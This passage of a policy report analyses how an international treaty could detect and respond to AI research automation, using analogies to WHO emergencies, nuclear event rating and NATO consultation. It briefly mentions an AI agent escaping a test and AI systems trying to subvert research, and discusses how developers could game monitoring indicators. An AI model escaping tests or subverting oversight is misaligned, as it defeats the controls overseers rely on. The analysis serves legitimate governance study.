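The WHO's emergency committee only advises the Director-General, so a divided committee can't block a decision, and one named person is accountable for it. Separating advice from decision in this way doesn't depend on a discrete event. It is most useful when the evidence is unclear, because the experts can report that they disagree instead of settling on a compromise.

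For AI, a technical panel could publish its estimate of the acceleration factor, with a range and an explanation of any disagreement. A separate official would then have two weeks to decide. At Anthropic, by contrast, two executives make the final decision on an assessment their own staff prepared.

Patel and George suggest giving the WHO's committee a scoring form that records the evidence for and against each criterion, partly to counter complaints that its decisions are arbitrary. An AI panel's form would also need to list evidence the panel requested but didn't get, because even an independent committee can judge only the evidence it sees. A decision-maker should know about any gap, such as METR's missing check on Anthropic's computing power, before relying on the estimate.

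The Director-General's declarations lead only to non-binding recommendations, and governments would be unlikely to let one official stop the training of AI models. They might let that official issue a lower-level alert that committed them to much less.

### Alarms with several levels

The best-known graded alarm is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990 to help officials explain to the public how serious an event is. It has seven levels, plus level zero for events that don't matter for safety.

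| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Explosion of a waste tank at Mayak, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | The Thorp leak, 2005 |
| 2 | Incident | Backup power failure at Forsmark, 2006 |
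| 1 | Anomaly | A minor fault in a safety component |

Officials rate nuclear events by harm to people and the environment, loss of containment inside the plant, and the failure of safety systems, so they can rate an event in which nothing escaped. At Forsmark in 2006, two of four backup generators failed to start after an electrical fault. No radiation leaked, but Sweden rated the event at level 2. A similar scale would be useful for AI incidents, because an agent's escape from a test is worth recording even if it does no damage.

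Each level on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale represents an event roughly ten times as severe as the level below, so officials can often choose the right one from poor data. When Japan raised Fukushima to level 7 in April 2011, one of its agencies estimated the release as equivalent to 370,000 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine, and another estimated 630,000. Both figures were far above the level 7 threshold of several tens of thousands, so the disagreement did not affect the rating.

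The rating still took a month. Japan had provisionally rated the accident level 4 and then level 5, while France's nuclear regulator said in mid-March that it was a 5 or 6. The country where an accident happens assigns the rating, but no duty under the notification convention depends on it, so Japan's low early ratings did not delay anyone's obligations, as they would have if the scale had been a trigger.

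A scale for AI research automation can't have steps as wide as those on the nuclear scale. METR's interval for Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the top is about 1.9 times the bottom. Only two or three steps of that width fit between an acceleration factor of 1 (no speed-up) and OpenAI's higher threshold of 5. With seven levels, analysts often couldn't tell neighbouring levels apart, and the scale would look more precise than it was.

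#### The new top level in the health regulations

In June 2024, governments amended the health regulations to add the "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing public health emergency of international concern. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. The Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency only if a communicable disease already qualifies for the lower level and meets four further conditions. The disease must have done, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely to and within several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid, fair and stronger international action involving the whole of government and society.

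In May 2026, Tedros determined that the Ebola epidemic was a public health emergency of international concern but did not meet the conditions for a pandemic emergency, according to WHO. He could therefore call for urgent action without suggesting that a pandemic like COVID-19 had begun.

In January 2020, the COVID-19 committee asked for "an intermediate level of alert", which would have let it issue a warning before its members agreed on a full emergency. Governments considered an "early action alert" of this kind while negotiating the amendments, but dropped it.

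Not every country accepted the new level. *Update from the World Health Organization* (Shideed and Barragán Montes) counted 184 of the 197 parties as bound by the 2024 amendments, and the number has probably risen since. The United States, Brazil, Italy and Argentina were among the thirteen still under older versions. In HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the American health and state departments wrongly objected that the changes would give the WHO "the ability to order global lockdowns". The WHO's recommendations are non-binding at both levels. A government that rejects a non-binding alarm seems even less likely to let an international official trigger a binding pause on AI training.

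#### Consultation before collective defence

Under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, a step below Article 5, the allies consult whenever the territory, political independence or security of one of them is under threat "in the opinion of any of them". A single government can therefore request consultations without proving that the threat exists. Turkey did so in 2003 because it feared an Iraqi attack that had not happened. France, Germany and Belgium initially resisted planning for Turkey's defence, but NATO eventually sent surveillance aircraft and missile defences. In September 2025, Poland used Article 4 after about twenty Russian drones entered its airspace, and NATO began a new air defence operation two days later.

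Allies had invoked Article 4 nine times by the end of that month, and Article 5 once. Nine is still few for a clause that any member can invoke at will, so there is little sign that a low threshold leads to constant false alarms.

The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI also proposed a meeting after a capability threshold is crossed. If any party could convene that meeting based on its own opinion, as in NATO, nobody would need to decide first whether the threshold had been crossed. This right to convene a meeting is probably the easiest feature of these treaties to copy.

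#### Why several levels suit a gradual process

With a single threshold, governments must choose between doing nothing and doing something expensive, and those that want to wait can cite the uncertainty for months. In the earlier example, with a 25 percent margin of error, a government that insisted on proof would not accept that the threshold had been crossed until month 17, seven months late.

If there is also a lower level at 1.5, where developers have to admit inspectors, inspections begin in month 10. The true factor is then 2.0 and the lower bound of the estimate is 1.5, so even the strictest government has to accept that the lower level applies. If the inspectors' better data cut the margin of error to 10 percent by month 13, when the true factor is 2.3, the lower bound is 2.07. The same government then has to accept that the higher level applies, four months earlier than it otherwise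 would have.

The lower level makes the higher one easier to apply, but only if inspectors get real access at the lower level. Parties could also stay at the lower level, holding meetings and exchanging reports while they dispute every move to the higher one.

Governments would have less to argue about if the treaty attached duties to each level in advance, such as monthly reports at one level, inspections at the next and a limit on training runs at the top. This doesn't require a visible event, but it does make the measurement matter more, because everyone knows which duties a higher number will bring. Inspectors measured Iran's breach of its uranium caps precisely, but other governments were still divided over how to respond, which shows why a treaty needs to settle the response as well as the limit.

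### Emergency measures that lapse

The WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. Governments accept emergency measures more readily when the measures end by default, and the deadline forces a review of the evidence. For the 2026 Ebola epidemic, the WHO published recommendations in May and replaced them in August and November. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) set out different recommendations for groups of countries according to their risk. Xinhua reported that the November version called for faster trials of vaccines and treatments, and for more action where transmission was increasing.

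The WHO can also move a long-running problem onto a slower schedule. After the first mpox emergency ended, it issued standing recommendations in August 2023. These also have an end date. The WHO later extended them to 20 August 2026 but kept the right to end them sooner. But renewal can become routine. The WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still renewing it more than eleven years later.

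A pause on AI training could also lapse every three months unless a new determination renewed it. Lapse doesn't depend on a discrete starting event, and it would limit the damage from an unnecessary pause. However, AI has no equivalent of the countdown used to declare an Ebola outbreak over. Kenya and Nigeria had Ebola cases in 2026, and each began a 42-day countdown after which it could declare its outbreak over, according to WHO. A developer that has learned to automate its research doesn't forget how, so the danger would remain when the pause lapsed, and the developer might have spent the three months buying chips.

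How long a pause lasts therefore depends heavily on the rule for renewing it. Suppose five governments vote every three months, and each has a 90 percent chance of supporting renewal, independently of the others. The pause has a 12 percent chance of being renewed four times in a row if the vote must be unanimous, and a 97 percent chance if a majority is enough. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a pause that any one party can end is unlikely to last a year. The WHO avoids this problem by letting its Director-General renew recommendations, which works because they aren't binding.

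### Help for the party that reports

Governments adopted the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency on the same day as the notification convention, and it took effect in February 1987. A country in trouble can ask any other party, or the IAEA, for help, even if the accident began somewhere else. It specifies what it needs. The countries it asks must promptly decide whether they can provide it, but they don't have to agree. Governments tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send.

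The country that asks for help keeps overall control of the work on its territory, and both sides must protect confidential information. Help may be free, or the country may have to repay some of the cost. Brazil sought assistance under the convention in 1987, after scavengers in the city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Four people died, and the authorities checked more than 100,000 others for contamination.

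The offer of help makes reporting more attractive, because a government that hides an accident can't easily ask for foreign doctors. This incentive works only when the reporting country has an emergency it wants to end, but outsiders don't need to be able to see the emergency. A developer that had lost control of an AI agent might welcome help on similar terms, particularly the promise of confidentiality. A developer that has crossed a research-automation threshold probably doesn't feel that it needs help, because it sees its research as going very well.

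It would need a different reward. Governments are negotiating one for outbreaks as part of the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 percent of their production available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. But governments missed their original deadline of May 2026 for the detailed terms, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new one. They will probably also find it hard to agree on what AI developers should get.

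Governments could offer a developer that reports early help in protecting its models from theft, or computing time for safety research. Under competition law in the United States and the European Union, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to report it can escape the fines that the others pay, so each member worries that another will report first. An AI agreement could similarly reduce the first reporting developer's penalties for past breaches. It would also have to apply any slowdown to all developers, or offer a reward large enough to make up for falling behind competitors.

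A reward for reporting can be added to the earlier calculation as *H*, its value to the developer. Reporting is now the better choice when *R* − *H* is less than *p*(*R* + *S*) − *G*, where *R* is the loss from restrictions, *p* the chance of discovery, *S* the extra penalty for silence and *G* the value of the progress made in secret. Suppose *G* and *H* are each half of *R*. If outsiders have an even chance of finding out, the penalty has to exceed *R*, instead of twice *R* without the reward. If their chance is one in five, the penalty has to exceed four times *R*, instead of six and a half times. A generous reward therefore lowers the penalty needed to make reporting the better choice, but it can't replace a decent chance of discovery.

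### The features compared

"Partly" means that a feature would need a substantial change before it could work for AI research automation.

| Feature | Does it survive? | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report what is likely | Yes | Developers hand over forecasts that they also use for business decisions |
| Acting on unofficial reports | Yes | Someone can check the developer's reply |
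| Contact points staffed at all hours | Yes | The staff can reach people who know about unreleased models |
| Fixed deadlines | Partly | The clock starts on a set date, not with the developer's own assessment |
| Expert advice separate from the decision | Yes | The experts see the full evidence and list anything they didn't get |
| Graded alarms | Yes | There are only a few levels, and the lowest commits governments to little |
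| Consequences agreed in advance | Partly | The duties increase level by level |
| Measures that lapse unless renewed | Partly | No single party can block renewal |
| Help for the party that reports | Partly | The reward is worth having for a developer that isn't in trouble |

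## Which parts have to be rebuilt

Reporting deadlines, advisory panels and renewal votes help only if somebody has evidence that a developer has crossed a threshold. For AI research automation, drafters would need a new trigger condition, a new observer and a new burden of proof, which settles who loses when the evidence is unclear. No replacement has general support yet. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes "broad agreement" that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like" on the page for its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*.

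### Acts that have a date

Nobody can date the moment an ability appears, but a treaty could be triggered by something the developer does on a known day, such as starting a large training run, giving staff a new model for research, or removing a human approval from the research process. Each of these requires a decision, which leaves records and witnesses. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) also treats the start of recursive self-improvement as a choice, which one party makes while another faces the same choice. Conitzer argues that there are not even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. This is a reason to favor a trigger that doesn't depend on predicting them.

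A large training run is the easiest of these acts to define. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American research group behind Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, suggests in its *Summary* that the United States and China could begin by notifying each other of major runs in advance. But a developer can get around this trigger by splitting a run into parts or improving an existing model through many small rounds of training. MIRI's draft partly deals with this by setting a separate, lower limit for post-training, the further training a model gets after its initial run.

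Internal use matters more than public release for research automation. A trigger on internal use would have required Anthropic to give notice of Model 2 on the day staff began using it, probably at least a month before the public heard of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that recent high-profile incidents involved models that developers had not released, so rules that start at public release would have missed them. It also cites a proposal for a compulsory waiting period before a developer may use a new model for AI research.

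Access to a new model usually spreads from one team to the next, and a developer may produce dozens of versions that differ only slightly. Drafters could require notice when the fiftieth employee gets access, but a developer could then limit access to 49 employees and ten thousand AI agents, so the rule would have to count agents as well.

Removing human approval is closest to the danger and the easiest act to disguise. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments as people directed. People still direct the work in that account, so it would not have met a trigger based on removing them. A developer that wanted to avoid the trigger could keep a person whose only job was to click "approve".

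Bodkin and colleagues found some evidence that people can keep approving work while reviewing it less closely. In open-source AI projects, people formally reviewed about 80 percent of code changes with no detected AI use, both in early 2024 and in 2026. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46 percent of the earlier rate for those changes, and to 36 percent for changes that used AI. Longer, more repetitive code might need fewer comments per line, and open-source projects differ from frontier developers. Still, a treaty inspection that only checked whether somebody had approved each change would have found almost no difference between the two years for changes with no detected AI use.

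### Proxies that drift

A proxy trigger based on training compute requires no judgement about a model's abilities, but it becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a fixed limit is twice as high as it should be after about seven and a half months.

Automating AI research makes the drift worse. If the pace of algorithmic progress tripled, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, the compute needed would fall 27-fold each year, and the limit would be off by a factor of two after two and a half months. The proxy loses accuracy fastest when research is accelerating, which is when accuracy matters most. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold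 on its own.

Drafters could schedule revisions to the thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of earlier proposals, gives suggested intervals ranging from a year to "every couple of months". MIRI's draft would let the head of a technical body change key thresholds for up to thirty days in an emergency. After that, an executive council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve the change. An automatic rule that cut the limit to a third of its previous level every year would avoid a vote, but it would cover smaller and smaller developers, and eventually ordinary computers.

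Spending is easier to check than compute, but a spending limit would also go out of date because a dollar buys more computing each year.

There is also little agreement on where a compute limit should start. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. They call compute thresholds "necessary if imperfect" and treat them as an initial filter. That use is easier to defend than using compute to decide when research has become dangerously fast, because errors matter less. If a developer's total computing capacity determines only whether the treaty covers it, an error would mean some unnecessary paperwork or a missed small company.

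One researcher, in a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, raised a more general doubt, saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. This applies to triggers based on dated acts as well as those based on compute. Parties can more easily agree that such a trigger has been met, but they can be less sure that it matters.

### Several indicators at once

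Combining measures could reduce the dependence on any one of them. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics for the extent of AI research automation and its effects. They include tests of AI on research tasks, staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and counts of incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert the research. Four of the others could plausibly feed a trigger:

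| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | Models reach the same test score with much less compute | Better data |
| Distribution of compute | More compute goes to AI agents working inside the company | Fewer outside customers |
| Capital share | Compute takes a larger share of research spending | Higher chip prices or larger training runs |
| AI permission lists | Agents may take more important actions without human approval | Managers grant permissions that staff rarely use |

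Chan and colleagues don't expect any single metric to track automation perfectly, so they recommend reading the metrics together. They acknowledge that many are lagging indicators, which show automation only after it has happened. If AI did nearly all the research while people still chose its overall direction, automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. Chan and colleagues also warn that developers, who would collect most of the data themselves, might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

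The metrics also lack trigger values. Bodkin and colleagues ask what value would indicate excessive risk, and note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its published figures would lead to limits. Chan and colleagues designed the metrics mainly to inform decisions, so the missing thresholds are a gap in the policies more than a fault in the metrics.

#### A two-of-four rule

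Suppose drafters choose a value for each of four indicators, and the trigger is met when at least two reach their values, much as Annex 2 of the health regulations requires two yes answers. Each indicator has a 10 percent chance of reaching its value when nobody has crossed the capability threshold, and a 70 percent chance when somebody has. These figures are invented because there are too few agreed crossings to measure real ones.

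Suppose a trigger requires at least two of four indicators, each with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm and a 70 percent chance of detecting a real crossing. If the indicators are independent, the chance that at least two give a false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 5 percent. Replacing 0.1 with 0.7 and 0.9 with 0.3 gives a 92 percent chance of detecting a real crossing. Four mediocre indicators thus make a fairly good trigger. But if all four rely on the same developer data and always move together, the trigger performs no better than a single indicator, with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm and a 70 percent chance of detection.

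A mixed case is more likely. Suppose two indicators come from the developer's records and move together, while the other two are independent. An error in the records then produces two alarms at once, which is enough to meet the trigger.

| Indicators and rule | False alarm | Detection of a real crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent, any two | 5 percent | 92 percent |
| Four that move together, any two | 10 percent | 70 percent |
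| Two that move together and two independent, any two | 11 percent | 85 percent |
| The same four, but the two must come from different sources | 3 percent | 78 percent |

In the third row, the rule gives more false alarms than a single indicator. Requiring two different sources cuts false alarms to 3 percent but also misses more real crossings. A treaty should therefore count sources rather than indicators.

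Deliberate falsification is worse than an honest error. If the developer keeps its two indicators from reaching their values, the trigger depends on both of the others, and the chance of detection falls to 49 percent. If the developer controls three of the four, it can prevent the trigger from ever being met.

Drafters could take one indicator from each of four sources: the developer's computing logs, chip sales and public accounts, tests that outside assessors run themselves, and confidential interviews with staff. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could start by estimating headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources. The four sources would still not be fully independent, since a commercial boom could affect several of them. Even the good version of the rule, applied every quarter, would give at least one false alarm in about one year out of five, so the harm from a false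 alarm has to be kept small.

### Who has to prove what

The parties could assess each developer on fixed dates instead of waiting for a trigger, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer do with their control measures. The treaty could also require the parties to presume, at each assessment, that the developer has crossed the threshold unless it shows otherwise.

Scholefield and colleagues describe both sides of this argument. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed a treaty of their own, want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries do. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes governments will have to prove danger and wants tests clear enough to persuade politicians and the public that a pause is justified.

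The burden of proof also affects whether developers benefit from good data. In the earlier example, where the acceleration factor rises by 0.1 a month and reaches 2 in month 10, the duty would begin in these months:

| Who has to prove their case | Margin of error of 25 percent | Margin of error of 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, that the factor has reached 2 | Month 17 | Month 12 |
| The developer, that it has not | Month 6 | Month 8 |

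If governments have the burden of proof, a developer with poor data gets more than four extra months before the duty applies, so it gains by withholding evidence. If the developer has the burden, poor data brings the duty forward by about two months, so redactions and delays would hurt the developer.

The drawback is that a developer may be unable to prove it hasn't crossed the threshold. Britain's AI Security Institute, which Scholefield and colleagues quote, has said that current evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Tests also saturate as models improve, so the margin of error may grow and the presumption could become permanent. METR's interval for Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, includes 2, so the company would have failed to rebut the presumption in October 2026 even if its true factor was well below 2.

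A reversed burden of proof would be a poor basis for heavy duties, such as stopping a company's research, but a reasonable one for light duties, such as admitting more inspectors. A mistaken inspection does much less harm than a mistaken pause, and it produces evidence that the developer can use to rebut the presumption against it.

#### How early an early threshold has to be

The parties can also deal with uncertainty by setting the threshold well below the point of danger, as the 2015 agreement did with Iran's uranium stockpile. The margin they need depends on how wrong the measurement may be and how long they take to act.

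Suppose the duty must start by the time the factor reaches 2, estimates may be 25 percent too low, and six months pass between the date of the data and the start of the duty. The factor rises by 0.6 in six months, so the trigger has to be met when the true factor is 1.4. The estimate may then be only 1.05, so the threshold has to be set that low. It would then apply to almost any developer that uses AI, and the duty would in effect be a standing obligation.

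If estimates are at most 10 percent too low and the parties act within three months, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.5. A useful early threshold thus requires better measurement and faster decisions. The main objection to an early threshold is that it restricts developers before anyone can point to harm. Governments may also stop taking it seriously after seeing several crossings without bad consequences.

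#### Testing whether people understand the work

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a version of the reversed burden that applies to people instead of models. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it at short notice. The meeting might last up to ninety minutes. The researchers can't use AI to produce their answers, and at least one of them has to be able to explain each important aspect of the work. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

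If the researchers fail, the developer must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until they have closed the gap. If they don't hold the meeting in time, the result is "Unable to Assess", which carries the same restrictions until they do, so a developer can't gain time by avoiding the assessment.

If a quarter of a developer's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. These numbers depend very little on how many projects the developer has, which helps when AI multiplies its output. They assume random selection and independent failures. If most failures are in one team, and the auditors may take up only a limited amount of that team's time, they could easily miss the problem.

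No frontier developer has tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading standards as immature. The audits address the worry that people will stop noticing mistakes, but they measure understanding, not speed. A developer whose researchers understood everything could still double its pace and leave governments short of time. In a treaty, the audits would work best as a check on whether the people giving approval still understand what they are approving.

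### Assessors who are already inside

All of these replacements work better if outside assessors have access before any trigger is met. Assessors who arrive only after a threshold is crossed have no baseline of their own and must first learn how the company works. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem because they routinely visit plants and check the plants' records.

According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to bringing in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has asked governments to make this compulsory. That makes standing access one of the more realistic proposals.

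The objection is that access on a developer's terms can give the developer's figures more credibility than they deserve. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) says METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. He also points out that Anthropic commissioned the October assessment, which came out shortly before the company's share offering. METR takes no payment from developers, but evaluators in general have very few companies to work with, and each company can turn them away, as Bodkin and colleagues point out.

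A treaty could have an international agency appoint and pay the assessors, and let developers redact the published report but not the version that goes to the decision-maker. Governments would probably find it harder to agree on the assessors' nationality. MIRI's draft would require both American and Chinese inspectors on site to approve the larger training runs it permits. Each government would have to let its main rival's representatives into its most valuable laboratories, where even a brief look at a new method might be worth a great deal.

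### The case for limits without a trigger

Scher and colleagues would avoid much of this machinery by applying their caps on training runs from the start. Their agreement would also require monitored facilities for any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Better algorithms would weaken these limits, so the agreement would also restrict research into such algorithms.

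Their main argument against waiting is that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so the limits have to come before the training run that produces it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as training, which is more invasive. A model that can automate much of AI research might also find algorithms that make up for restrictions on chips. While governments waited, chips would continue to spread, and states might build secret facilities that don't exist today.

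Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that is closer to a trigger. A model that exceeds a compute threshold would need audits of the model, the developer's security and the developer's risk management. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and examine the model periodically during development. If they found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure development paused.

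The proposal is ambiguous about who bears the burden of proof. It states that the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which puts the burden on the developer. But the pause follows only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, so they would have to prove the danger. An institute that couldn't tell either way would be neither convinced nor able to order a pause. Given the state of AI testing, that could be the most common result.

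#### What the limits would cost

Scher and colleagues openly acknowledge the drawbacks of their plan. Governments would give up beneficial AI abilities, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. The United States would lose its technological lead. Monitoring researchers and chips could also help an authoritarian government, although they think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of this.

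The limits would apply before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about four times that. Existing models could stay in use, but companies could not train new ones at that scale. Scholefield and colleagues recognise that the public and politicians may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, so they want compulsory incident reporting to come first.

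Sovereignty is another obstacle. MIRI's draft allows signatories, as a last resort, to use narrowly targeted cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks). The current American administration rejects even talks that drift towards global governance, so it seems very unlikely to accept this.

Much of the disagreement is about probability. Scher and colleagues write that many experts see roughly a 10 percent chance that future AI advances cause human extinction, and a risk that high easily justifies very large sacrifices. The same reasoning would lead a government that puts the chance at one in ten thousand to a different conclusion. People who are unsure of the probability have a better case for light standing obligations, such as giving assessors access, than for a permanent cap on training. MIRI itself expects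 governments to reach the full agreement in stages, beginning with a joint commitment not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

### How the limits would end

A limit without a trigger still needs a way to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of these treaties specified conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave.

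Finke then graded possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training. A fixed end date is easy to verify but a poor guide to whether the danger has passed. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations is a much more accurate guide, though harder to verify. A long period without AI incidents is only weak evidence, because the limits may have prevented them, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. Scher and colleagues would want to see several years of success in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

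Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties can't agree on those conditions in time, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. This means they don't have to define safety when they sign. But a government that wants the limits to end could refuse every proposal until the time runs out.

The two drafts also differ on how quickly a party may leave. Finke suggests four months' notice, based on the fastest that a frontier data centre has been built, so that a party isn't trapped while an outsider catches up. MIRI asks for twelve months, to give the others time to make sure the departing country doesn't keep the capacity to build superintelligence. A treaty could combine these periods by ending a country's training limits after four months but keeping the assessors in place for twelve.

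### A specimen clause

The clause below uses compute to decide who is covered, dated acts to trigger reports, and standing access to provide evidence. It reverses the burden of proof only for the lighter duties. The numbers are illustrative.

> This article applies to every developer whose total computing capacity exceeds a limit that the Agency resets every six months. The Agency appoints and pays assessors, and each developer gives them the access its own researchers have, at all times. A developer notifies the Agency within three days when it starts a large training run, first uses a new model in its research, or removes a human approval from that research. Assessors estimate each developer's acceleration factor every quarter and audit whether its staff understand a random sample of their work. The Agency presumes that a developer has reached a factor of 1.5 unless the developer shows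 otherwise. Until it does, the developer accepts monthly assessments and removes no further human approvals. If at least two indicators from different sources show that any developer has reached a factor of 2, the Director decides within fourteen days whether that developer has reached it. If so, all developers keep new training runs below an agreed size. These limits lapse after three months unless a majority of the parties renews them. A party may withdraw, in which case its training limits end four months after it gives notice and the assessors' access ends after twelve.

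The clause could still fail. A secret state programme would not declare its computing capacity, so paragraph 1 would apply to it only if another government found the site. The different sources in paragraph 6 might all rely on the same developer data, because even an assessor's own tests require access to the unreleased model. If they did, the rule would be much weaker than it looked.

Research could also accelerate too quickly for quarterly estimates. In the square-root model, the factor rises from 2.1 to 5.5 as AI's share of the work goes from 90 to 99 percent. If that took four months, the assessors might produce only one estimate in that time, and the developer's research would already be moving faster than it showed. The notices under paragraph 3 would arrive sooner, but they would only report that a new model was in use, not how much it had sped up the research.

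Above all, the clause needs both the United States and China to take part. If either withdrew during a pause, its developers could resume large training runs after four months, and the remaining governments would have little reason to vote for another renewal.
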